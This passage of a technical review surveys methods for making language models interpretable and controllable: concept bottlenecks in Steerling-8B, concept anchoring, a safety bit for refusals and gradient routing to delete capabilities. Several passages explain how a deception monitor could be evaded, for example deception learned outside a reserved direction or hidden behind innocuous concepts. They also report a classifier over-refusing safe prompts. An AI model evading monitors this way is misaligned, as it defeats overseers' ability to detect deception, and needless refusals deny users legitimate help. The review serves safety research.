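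The report on Steerling-8B also gives a concept contribution of 88%. This is the share of the token scores, in absolute value, that comes through the concept module. It counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't show how much comes through the named ones. For example, contributions of 1 from named concepts, 6 from unnamed ones and 1 from the residual would give the same figure. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats paths that bypass the named concepts as a possible source of leakage, since they can carry information about those concepts as well as about the task.

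The concept loss of 0.002 is an average over tens of thousands of concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. If each chunk had ten concepts, a model that gave every concept the same small probability regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.003.

### Entanglement late in training

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens. The independence loss stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the last third and peaked at around 2.7. They attribute the rise to two schedules that became demanding at the same time, one hiding most of the input tokens and the other relying more on the model's own predicted concepts. With less context and less correction, the known and unknown parts came to hold overlapping information.

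This had not shown up in their small trial runs, so a developer who tests a separation method only on small models could miss a failure that appears late in a long run.

The developers then trained the model on a further 150 billion tokens, a stage called mid-training. They hid fewer tokens and revised the loss so that it also penalised dependence between the known part and the residual. The independence loss fell, but it rose again when they trained the model to follow instructions.

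| Stage | Independence loss | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 1.907 | 85.1% |
| After mid-training | 1.546 | 87.6% |
| After instruction training | 2.863 | 89.3% |

The final value is higher than the pretraining peak, even though training still included the independence loss. By this measure, the version that people would use as an assistant is the most entangled of the three. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where the assistant's text can differ greatly from the user's.

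The comparison is imperfect because the loss depends on both the size of the activations and how strongly they are related. Doubling the length of both parts would multiply the loss by 16 without changing any correlation. Some of the rise, and some of the earlier improvement, could therefore come from a change of scale. A scale-free measure, or a probe for each named concept in the unknown part and the residual, would settle the question.

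### Steering worked only after training for it

A model built around named concepts should be easy to steer with them. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's vector to the activations, from a chosen layer onwards, while the model generated 128 tokens. A judge model scored how strongly the concept appeared and how good the text was, each from 0 to 2. They combined the two average scores with a harmonic mean, which penalises a method that does well on one but poorly on the other.

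| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt that named and described it, but it reduced output quality considerably. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model having been trained without added concept vectors.

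The architecture makes such failures possible because the module detects a concept with one set of weights and represents it with another, and no pretraining loss requires the two to match. Adding a concept's vector to the activations therefore may not activate the concept. A developer who wants to control the concept has to train the connection between its detection and its representation.

During mid-training, the developers trained the model on about 400 million tokens of text with concept labels on individual tokens. They added concept vectors at the relevant positions and used two new losses. One rewarded the model for activating the added concept, and the other for giving more probability to words characteristic of it. Afterward, the model activated the target concept in a single step.

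In two ten-billion-token trial runs that differed only in the steering training, the harmonic mean was 1.088 without it and 1.189 with it. The score before mid-training was 1.020, so ordinary mid-training probably accounts for some of the improvement. The final score of 1.148 is close to the 1.156 for prompting, but the prompting score comes from the model before mid-training, and mid-training may also have improved the model's response to prompts.

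### A clinical test

In March 2026, Basu and colleagues tested whether editing Steerling-8B's concepts could correct its mistakes. They gave the model 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. The model flagged 51 of the hazards. The editing test used the 132 hazards in cases written by a physician. The model had flagged 47 of these and missed 85.

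For each case, they picked the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard and replaced the model's activations with chosen values. As a control, they did the same with random concepts.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set high, within the range seen in correct detections | 19 | 24 |
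| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

The difference between the hazard concepts and the random ones was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.84). Basu and colleagues attribute this to sparse activations, 99.92% of which were below 0.01. The hazard concepts were about equally active whether the model caught the hazard (0.053 on average) or missed it (0.051). They infer that the named concepts contribute almost nothing to the output. This is compatible with the developers' high figure for concept contribution if most of that contribution comes from unnamed concepts.

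The result is a real failure of control, but it is weaker evidence against the design than it first appears. Before any editing, the model flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart. Suppose each edit had redrawn the model's answer at random, with the same chance as before of flagging a hazard. The edits would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 detections, which is close to what the random edits did. The model may have had little knowledge of hazards for the concepts to bring out. Basu and colleagues also overwrote the activations in the concept module, whereas the developers steer by adding vectors in earlier layers.

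Results for another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, suggest that the difficulty is not limited to concept bottlenecks. A linear probe on Qwen separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, but the model itself flagged only 45% of the hazards. At the highest strength, steering with a direction computed after training corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost 4 of 65 correct detections. This was a better result than the built-in concepts gave in Steerling-8B, but it left about three quarters of the misses uncorrected.

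### Explanations that only look right

Training a model to match interpretability labels may make its explanations look better without making them accurate. The concept loss rewards a "deception" unit for activating on text that the annotator labelled deceptive. The unit could do this perfectly while the layers below it produced deceptive text by some other means. Once the labels are part of training, agreement with them is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is right.

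Madsen and colleagues answer by separating two questions. The first is whether a concept has the effect attributed to it. Since the named concepts lie on the path to the output, removing one that contributes 2 to a token's score lowers that score by exactly 2. The second is whether the concept's name describes it fully. If a unit called "sports" also encoded gender, the effect attributed to it would still be correct, but its name would be incomplete. They classify leakage as this second kind of failure.

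They checked the names in two ways. In a blind comparison, people rated from 1 to 5 how well various names fitted a concept's characteristic words. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This supports the concept list, but it doesn't test what the trained units respond to. In the other check, a judge model rated how well the words that each concept's vector promotes match its name, and the average after mid-training was 3.77 out of 5. The pretraining losses did not directly reward this match, so it was fairly independent evidence at first. It became less independent during mid-training, when one of the steering losses rewarded concepts for promoting characteristic words.

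The developers' answer is convincing for the final step from concepts to token scores. It doesn't cover the layers that compute the activations, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim to make the whole model understandable. A model could work out a lie in those layers and then write it using concepts such as "customer service" and "polite tone". The contributions would all be correct without revealing the lie.

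Madsen and colleagues say that their list of concepts mostly describes what a passage is about, which raises a further problem for safety. A unit trained on passages about fraud, and rewarded for promoting words such as "scam", would detect discussion of fraud. A fraudulent message normally avoids those words, so it might not activate the unit. Deleting the concept could therefore leave a model that can still commit fraud even though it no longer discusses it.

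## Giving a concept a fixed direction during training

Steerling-8B learns a vector for each named concept, but nothing in its training keeps the vectors for related concepts apart. A developer could instead choose a direction before training and train the model to represent the concept along it. The choice of direction hardly matters, because rotating the residual stream doesn't change the model's output. The hard parts are getting the model to use that direction for the concept and keeping other concepts off it.

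### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, assigned concepts to the axes of one layer in an image classifier. Their module whitens the layer's activations by subtracting the mean and applying a linear transformation that leaves the coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Whitened activations stay white under any rotation, so the module can pick the rotation that gives examples of each concept high values on that concept's axis. Labels thus determine the rotation, which the impossibility theorem leaves undetermined. During training, the classifier learns with the rotation fixed, and the rotation is updated every 20 batches.

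Chen and colleagues put the module into four pretrained scene classifiers. After one extra pass through the data, accuracy was within one percentage point of the original. In a network with seven assigned concepts, images of different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.05, compared with 0.74 in a standard network. Images of the same concept also became less alike, but the ratio of different-concept to same-concept similarity still fell from 0.94 to 0.35. Training some coordinates to classify the concepts, without whitening, did not separate them, and the similarity between images of different concepts stayed at about 0.74.

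An axis assigned to a concept can represent only what its layer can compute. In the second layer, for example, the "airplane" axis responded most to white or grey objects on a blue background. Whitening also forces all axes to be uncorrelated, which Chen and colleagues say may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest giving related concepts a shared block of axes. Deception and harmfulness would probably need a shared block too.

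### How Sparse Concept Anchoring works

Whitening constrains every coordinate of a layer, but a safety team cares about only a few concepts. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, by Sandy Fraser and Patryk Wielopolski, constrains much less. They trained small autoencoders that compress a colour's red, green and blue values into a code of four or five numbers. They used red to stand in for a dangerous concept and assigned it the first axis, *v* = (1, 0, 0, 0).

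The network divides each code by its length, so every code *z* has length 1 and only its direction matters. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus weighted penalties of four kinds:

- The separation penalty is the average of (*z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples in a batch. The high power makes it very selective. Two codes 8 degrees apart contribute about 0.38, while two codes 26 degrees apart contribute about 0.00002.
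- The anchor loss, 1 − *z*·*v*, pulls labelled examples towards the assigned direction. It is 0 for a code along *v*, 1 for a code at right angles to it and 2 for the opposite code.
- The subspace loss adds up the squares of the coordinates outside a chosen set. If a concept belongs in the first two dimensions, the code (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) has a loss of 0.64. This suits concepts that need more than one dimension, such as hue, which forms a circle.
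- Repulsion terms do the reverse. One, max(0, *z*·*v*), penalises codes within 90 degrees of a direction. The other adds up the squares of the coordinates inside a reserved set. Both can apply to every example, so they need no labels.

The labels were sparse and noisy. Pure red received a label 8% of the time, and a typical orange would receive one 0.8% of the time. Each model had about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064, or 0.09%. But the 96,064 examples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of 512 colours, so the network saw each colour nearly 190 times. By the labelling formula, more than half of the labels would fall on the seven shades closest to pure red.

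Text rarely repeats like this, and the published abstract limits the label figure to "our setting". The same share of Steerling-8B's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens would be about a billion.

The penalties were also hard to balance. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed weights that worked well, so they watched the codes move during training and tuned a schedule by hand.

### Why deleting red also deleted cyan

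The experiment tested two interventions. Suppression subtracts, while the model runs, the part of a code that points towards red. Deletion permanently zeroes the weights that write to red's axis and those that read from it. The table shows how much each intervention increased the reconstruction error, which was close to zero beforehand.

| Colour | Suppression, anchor only | Deletion, anchor only | Suppression, with repulsion | Deletion, with repulsion |
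|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Red would have an error of 0.25 if it came out as middle grey, and 0.33 on average if it came out as a random colour. Both interventions therefore removed red almost completely, but with an anchor alone, deletion also removed cyan.

A two-dimensional colour wheel shows why. Red is at (1, 0), orange at (0.71, 0.71), lime at (0, 1) and cyan at (−1, 0). Suppression moves red to (0, 0) and orange to (0, 0.71). It leaves cyan unchanged because the program acts only on codes within 90 degrees of red, a threshold that appears in Fraser's notebook *Experiment 2.4.1*.

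Deletion doesn't allow that distinction, because a zeroed weight blocks negative values as well as positive ones. Cyan therefore loses its only nonzero coordinate, just as red does. The network then scales the tiny remainder to length 1, so the decoder receives a more or less arbitrary direction. Lime loses nothing because its first coordinate is already zero.

Placing cyan opposite red makes sense because the model needs distinct codes for different colours, and cyan is the colour least like red. In these models, Fraser and Wielopolski had also used the subspace loss to arrange bright colours in a wheel. But cyan's error still rose by 0.25 in a model with only the red anchor.

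As a remedy, *Experiment 2.8* (Fraser, 2025) pushed colours away from the point opposite red. This protected cyan but damaged yellow, magenta and many intermediate shades, and the median error after deletion rose from 0.00001 to 0.044. Colours that had left the far side of the axis had moved to red's side, so they still had a nonzero first coordinate, which deletion removed.

The version that worked also penalised any use of the first coordinate, positive or negative. Strong repulsion early in training cleared the axis, and the anchor loss then pulled red into the empty space. This model had a fifth dimension, which it probably needed. Colours vary in three ways, and codes of length 1 in four dimensions have three degrees of freedom, so clearing one axis would leave only two for the other colours. The model also had an extra hidden layer in its encoder and decoder, so the comparison doesn't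 isolate the effect of repulsion.

A direction reserved for deception could have the same problem if the model put candour at the other end. A monitor could ignore the negative side, but deleting the direction would remove both concepts. Language models may well use both ends of an axis, since Cammarata's audit had to treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate functions. A developer should check what is at the opposite end of a concept's direction before deleting that direction.

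A concept can be given more than one dimension. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined bright colours to two dimensions and then deleted both. Errors rose by 0.16 to 0.33 for the four bright colours they report, while black, grey and white were unaffected. The same approach might suit circular concepts in language models, such as the days of the week.

### How predictable the side effects are

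Fraser presents predictable side effects as the main advantage of anchoring. Suppression removes a component of length cos *θ* from a colour's code, where *θ* is the angle between that code and red. If the decoder is roughly linear, the squared error grows in proportion to cos² *θ*, so a colour 60 degrees from red should have a quarter of red's squared error. To test this, Fraser and Wielopolski compared each colour's error with the square of its similarity to red. In the reported model, the two matched closely (*R*² = 0.99).

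The theory is weaker for deletion, where errors followed the cube of similarity and the proposed explanation is only a hypothesis. In a language model, the geometry would give the size of an edit to the activations but not its effect on the text, because later layers can amplify a small change or dampen a large one.

The reported models were also unusually good. Across 60 runs of each experiment, selectivity (*R*²) was 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression and 0.86 ± 0.15 for deletion, so deletion depended heavily on the random seed. Fraser and Wielopolski discarded every run that another run beat on selectivity, reconstruction and organisation of the codes together, then picked the most selective of the rest, which scored 0.99 for suppression and 0.98 for deletion.

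To calculate selectivity, a team needs to measure how closely every test example resembles the concept. A formula can do this for red, but people would have to rate the examples for deception. A team could therefore train on very few labels and still need many careful ones to find out which run had worked. The same problem arose in the 14,000-model study.

The variation may be fixable. Fraser (2026), in *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, reports that the problem was solved in the autoencoders by choosing a target concept to which deletion redirects the removed one. A language model developer using this method would have to decide what should replace deception.

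### Safe Transformer's safety bit

In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) inserted a module halfway up an existing language model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The module reads the whole prompt and outputs a safety bit, *s*, where 1 means "help" and 0 means "refuse", along with several unlabelled bits. A linear layer turns all the bits into a vector, which the upper layers read through attention. Changing *s* from 0 to 1 always moves this vector by the same amount in the same direction, so the bit works like a concept direction with only two allowed positions.

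In the first of two training stages, Feng and colleagues froze the original model and trained the module to distinguish 18,000 unsafe prompts from 18,000 ordinary instructions. An extra loss pushed the unlabelled bits towards fair coin flips to limit what they could store.

In the second stage, they froze the lower layers and the classifier, and trained the upper part of the model to follow the bit. They used each of 9,000 ordinary prompts twice, once with a helpful answer and *s* = 1 and once with a stock refusal and *s* = 0. Because the prompt was the same both times, only the bit indicated which response to give.

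They tested the result on XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

| Model | Helped with safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the helpful answers only | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Bit set to "help" by hand | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit set to "refuse" by hand | 0.0% | 100% |
| Bit inferred by the model | 32.8% | 99.5% |

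Setting the bit to "refuse" worked every time. But with the bit set to "help", the model still refused 39% of the unsafe prompts, almost as many as the original model did. Feng and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence that they preserved the original model's behaviour. They also describe the bit as the only thing that controls refusal, but this result means that the older refusal mechanisms still work outside it.

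Information about the prompt also bypasses the module. When the model runs, it draws the unlabelled bits at random, so they can't describe the prompt. Changing them altered the wording of a poem but not the answers to factual questions. The prompt's content must therefore reach the upper layers through the ordinary activations. Information about harm can take the same route, so the bit shows what the classifier decided but not everything the model has detected.

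The inferred bit blocked about two thirds of the safe prompts in XSTest, including a question about how to kill a Python process, even though it had clearly separated safe from unsafe prompts on held-out data from its training sources. The safe and unsafe training prompts came from different collections, so the classifier could tell them apart by learning to detect alarming words, much as an honesty detector can learn to detect calmness rather than honesty.

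The new module lowered the average success rate of attacks from 24.1% for the original model to 2.2%, across three sets of harmful questions and four styles of attack. Some of this improvement probably comes from excessive caution, since a model that refused everything would score zero. On one set, attacks that appended a suffix still succeeded about a fifth of the time, compared with 5.8% for the model fine-tuned on helpful answers. The module also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 36.1% to 24.0%, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of mathematics in their training data.

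Safe Transformer shows that paired data can install a reliable switch for a simple behaviour in a small language model. It is weaker evidence about harmfulness as a concept, because the second stage taught the model only to choose between answering and refusing, and used ordinary prompts for both.

### Anchoring in a small transformer

Fraser has since tested anchoring in a small transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. The transformer completes equations such as "red + blue = purple" using 216 colours. The labels are closer to what a language model's developers might have, because they mark which equations contain red but not which token is red.

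Fraser planned six experiments publicly before running them. In the first, the anchor loss moved red to its assigned direction but also moved the other colours. Restoring the repulsion term reduced this drift, and keeping the term strong for longer contained it.

Limiting the anchor loss to the first colour in each equation helped even more, but a developer wouldn't know which tokens in a passage carry a concept like deception. Fraser therefore replaced the average loss over tokens with a soft minimum, so the loss acts mainly on the token already closest to the assigned direction. This picked out the red token whether it came first or second, and the model's accuracy was essentially unchanged.

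These results show that anchoring can place a simple concept in a transformer's residual stream. They don't yet show that the concept can be controlled there, because Fraser had not tested suppression or deletion in this model as of the latest progress report. The soft minimum might also work less well for deception, which often depends on a whole passage. A model could satisfy the loss by placing one incidental token, such as a quotation mark, in the assigned direction.

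The next experiments will anchor operations as well as colours. In another experiment, the model will judge whether a completed equation is true, to test whether suppression can stop it from producing an answer while leaving it able to recognise one. A safety team would want the same result for deception, so that a model could still recognise lies after losing the ability to produce them. Later stages in *SCA2* (2026), Fraser's project repository, move to small language models and then to fine-tuning existing ones, with sycophancy the leading candidate for a safety concept.

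Steering with a known concept vector also requires choosing how hard to push along it. In Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues had to calibrate the steering strength for each concept, because the same push changed token scores more for some concepts than for others. None of these projects has assigned deception a fixed direction in a language model and then deleted it, so the evidence for this approach still comes mainly from work on colours.

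### Whether the direction survives fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a model after pretraining, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. The experiments on concept whitening, anchored colours and the safety bit didn't test whether a concept keeps its assigned place after further training on a new task. The indirect evidence is mixed.

In the autoencoder with a reserved axis, the penalty on using that axis fell almost to zero halfway through the 1,500 training steps, but other colours were still absent from the axis at the end. This is mildly encouraging, although the task and data stayed the same throughout. In the transformer, other colours drifted towards red's direction unless repulsion stayed strong for long enough. The anchor loss seems to have caused that drift, so it might not recur in fine-tuning without an anchor.

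The evidence from Steerling-8B is less encouraging. Its independence loss nearly doubled during instruction training, although a change of scale could explain part of the rise.

Fraser and Wielopolski cite research showing that networks lose adaptability early in training, which might help a direction set at the start to last. But Chen and colleagues realigned a layer of a finished network in a single pass through the data. An arrangement that can be imposed so easily late in training may also be lost easily.

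Ordinary prediction loss doesn't change when the whole residual stream rotates, so it doesn't push the model to move deception away from its reserved direction. It also doesn't keep other concepts out of that direction or stop the model from forming a second representation of deception elsewhere. The second representation may be the more serious risk. If a company fine-tunes a model on unlabelled sales conversations, some of them misleading, the model could learn this new kind of deception outside the reserved direction. A monitor on that direction would then miss the new behaviour while still passing its original tests.

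A developer could keep the anchor and repulsion losses active during fine-tuning, which would require fresh labels for new kinds of deception. Another option is to freeze the relevant weights. Feng and colleagues froze their classifier during the second stage, so its output for a given prompt could not change. But neither measure constrains an outsider who has the weights. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such a person could set Safe Transformer's bit to "help".

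Deleting the concept before release would remove that switch, but it might leave traces. In the colour autoencoder, deletion can make the codes for red inputs unusually short before the network rescales them to length 1. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that an attacker could use these short codes to work out which capability the developer removed. They leave open whether this would make a practical attack possible.

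Fraser's colour transformer would be an easy place to test whether a concept keeps its assigned direction after further training. A researcher could fine-tune it on a new kind of equation without the anchor or repulsion losses, fit a new direction for red, and measure its angle to the assigned one. A probe on the rest of the residual stream would help reveal a second copy of the concept. Once deletion works in this model, the researcher could count how many examples it takes to teach the model red again, and compare that with the number needed by a model that never learned red.

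## Confining a capability to parameters that can be removed

Anchoring controls where a concept appears in a model's activations, but the parameters that compute the concept can lie anywhere in the network. If a developer deletes the reserved direction, those parameters remain, and fine-tuning may reconnect them through another direction. Gradient routing instead uses labels to decide which parameters each training example can update, so a developer can later delete the parameters that learned from the unwanted examples.

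### One training step

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. In ordinary training, the network makes a prediction, and backpropagation then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. An optimiser moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing leaves the prediction unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example's label. A mask value of 1 lets an update through, and 0 blocks it.

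Suppose a prediction is the sum of two neurons' outputs, 0.2 from an ordinary neuron and 0.3 from a reserved one, and the correct answer is 1. The prediction is 0.5 too low. If each step raises a neuron's output by a fifth of the error, ordinary training raises both by 0.1, to 0.3 and 0.4. But if the example is labeled "hazardous", the mask blocks the ordinary neuron's update, so only the reserved neuron's output rises, to 0.4. After many such examples, the reserved neuron's output approaches 0.8 and the prediction approaches 1. Deleting the reserved neuron then leaves a prediction of 0.2, which was the ordinary neuron's output before training on any hazardous examples.

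### Splitting digits and locating California

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They let images of 0–4 train the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and images of 5–9 only through the last 16. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. Its average error was 0.08 for images of 5–9 and 0.32 for images of 0–4, for which it produced nearly the same output whatever the digit.

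Routing produced this split only when combined with an L1 penalty on the code, like the one in sparse autoencoders. Without the penalty, even an autoencoder trained only on the digits 5–9 produced codes from which a decoder could reconstruct 0–4 equally well, presumably because the digits share so many strokes. Blocking the updates from some examples therefore doesn't stop the rest of a network from generalising to them.

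Their next experiment connects routing with concept directions. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they masked the gradient wherever the next token was "California", so that it could pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" had the output vector closest to that dimension. The vectors for Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Sacramento were also among the closest, although the masks had never applied to those words. Adding a single number to that dimension steered the model towards writing about California.

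A dimension that attracts related words is useful when labels are incomplete, but it makes narrow deletion harder. A developer who removed this dimension to delete the concept of California would probably also disturb Oregon, and perhaps Japan and China, which were among the 50 closest tokens. The list of closest tokens also doesn't show how much the model's other dimensions encode about California.

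### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call the useful side of this effect absorption. Training on labelled examples creates features in the reserved part of the network. Those features also lower the error on similar unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them.

In the two-neuron case, suppose an unlabelled hazardous example arrives after the reserved neuron's output has reached 0.8. The prediction is already right, so neither neuron changes. At the start of training, the same example would have raised the ordinary neuron's output to 0.3. Data filtering lacks this protection because it discards the labelled examples before training. No part of the filtered model has learned to handle hazardous examples, so the model learns in full from any that the filter missed.

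Data filters miss some hazardous documents or remove harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

Cloud and colleagues tested absorption on a small model trained on children's stories by trying to remove its ability to continue stories that mention trees or forests. When they hid some of the labels marking those stories, routing removed the ability more thoroughly than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 of the unwanted stories. Filtering was more robust when all the labels were available. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

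In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a reserved set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Brief retraining on ordinary text fixed most of the general damage. After further retraining on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

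Absorption also requires the reserved part to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an older design that gives each kind of text its own module and runs only one module at a time. DEMix showed no absorption, because its reserved module never took part in predictions on unlabelled text.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues refined the method and called their version Selective Gradient Masking. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the activations, which also changed the signal reaching earlier layers. It left some weights unprotected too, namely those that carry a layer's results back to the residual stream. Selective Gradient Masking computes all the gradients normally and then zeroes those of the parameters that must not change. It treats three groups of text differently:

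| Text | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved part only |
| Confidently labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on the middle group prepares the model to work without the reserved part.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They compared the result with a weak filter, which removed articles that a classifier had labelled as biology, and a strict filter. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, since those contain some biology.

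The table shows the compute penalty of each method. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would need 38% less training compute to perform equally well on that subject. The penalty should be high for biology and low for every other subject.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filtering | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filtering | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
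| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The negative penalties arise because the filtered models used the same compute on less text, so they trained on more of the general articles. Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology, and Shilov and colleagues emphasise that it produced a higher biology loss than either filter at any given level of other knowledge. But a developer choosing between the finished models might well prefer the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology and did far less damage to related subjects. Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering looks practical in this setting, but argue that it may fail for frontier models, which could learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses.

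The advantage of masking is clearer when many labels are missing. In another experiment, researchers trained models on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove Spanish. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled, the model with 64 million parameters learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. That is a leakage of about 0.7%, compared with 100% for filtering, by definition. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish is very easy to tell from English, and the missing labels were spread at random, which is less harmful than a systematic gap.

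Shilov and colleagues also found some direct evidence of absorption. When they measured the gradients from Spanish text with all masks switched off, the relative updates were much larger in the reserved part than elsewhere.

### How quickly the biology returned

To test whether the biology knowledge was really gone, the researchers fine-tuned the models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until each performed as well on biology as an ordinary model. Each fine-tuning step included about 260,000 tokens of biology.

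| Method | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 |
| Weak filtering | 325 |
| Strict filtering | 350 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 |

The last figure corresponds to about 92 million tokens, so recovering the subject took roughly two thirds as much biology text as the original training set contained. We would expect this if the knowledge was really absent.

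The masked model could have resisted relearning biology partly because it was slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped training early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. The masked model recovered biology about as slowly as the weakly filtered one, although its loss fell faster at first. They take this faster initial fall as a sign that the deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially.

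The model was also poor at biology before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. This matters only to a developer who wants to offer trusted users a capable version as well as releasing one without biology. A looser form of masking reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%.

### Several removable modules in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for developers who want a model both with and without a sensitive capability. Each MLP layer has a large core and one small module for each sensitive subject. Virology text, for example, passes through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time. To keep the core usable with or without the modules, training sometimes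 switches on a random module for general text.

When a larger share of the sensitive text updates the core, a model performs better on the topics meant to be kept, but also on the topics meant to be removed. In models trained on children's stories, increasing that share from none to all raised the compute ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on the kept topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 on the removed ones. A compute ratio of 0.5 means that a model does as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training.

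The main alternative was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model and learns a small correction to its weight matrices. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text alone and then trained one LoRA adapter for each subject. The next table compares several methods on the stories. "After fine-tuning" gives performance on the removed topics after a short attempt to reteach them.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | After fine-tuning |
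|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt, unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering. LoRA removed more of the capability but did worse on general stories. Even filtering left a ratio of 0.78, because a model can learn most of what it needs for a story about aliens from stories about other things.

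Roland and colleagues then used realistic data to train a model with 800 million parameters on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private software. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM and LoRA both performed about as well as filtering, whether tested on general text, kept subjects or removed subjects, and resisted fine-tuning about equally well. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five versions of the model, so it used five times as much compute. GRAM used no more training compute than one ordinary model, although its four modules together added 40% to the MLP parameters that a developer has to store.

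They repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, and performance on the removed subjects fell further behind an ordinary model's as size increased. But Roland and colleagues point out in a summary of the work that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and absolute ability is what matters to someone worried about misuse.

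Resistance to fine-tuning also increased with model size, but the test became easier to pass because fine-tuning always used about half a million tokens per subject. That was about 22% of the text on the subject in an ordinary training run for the smallest model, and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with more data could recover more of the capability.

With all four modules switched on, GRAM was as good at virology as it was with only the virology module on, whereas combining LoRA's adapters made it worse on every subject. One GRAM model can therefore serve 16 combinations of subjects. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, though GRAM did slightly worse on general text (0.96 against 0.99). Roland and colleagues attribute the difference in removal to absorption but haven't tested that explanation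 directly. The form of the modules seems unimportant, because a version of GRAM that used LoRA adapters instead of extra neurons gave similar results.

It is still uncertain how well the method would work in ordinary development. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives instruction training, the stage after which Steerling-8B was most entangled by its developers' measure. According to the summary, Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models.

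### Parameters compared with directions

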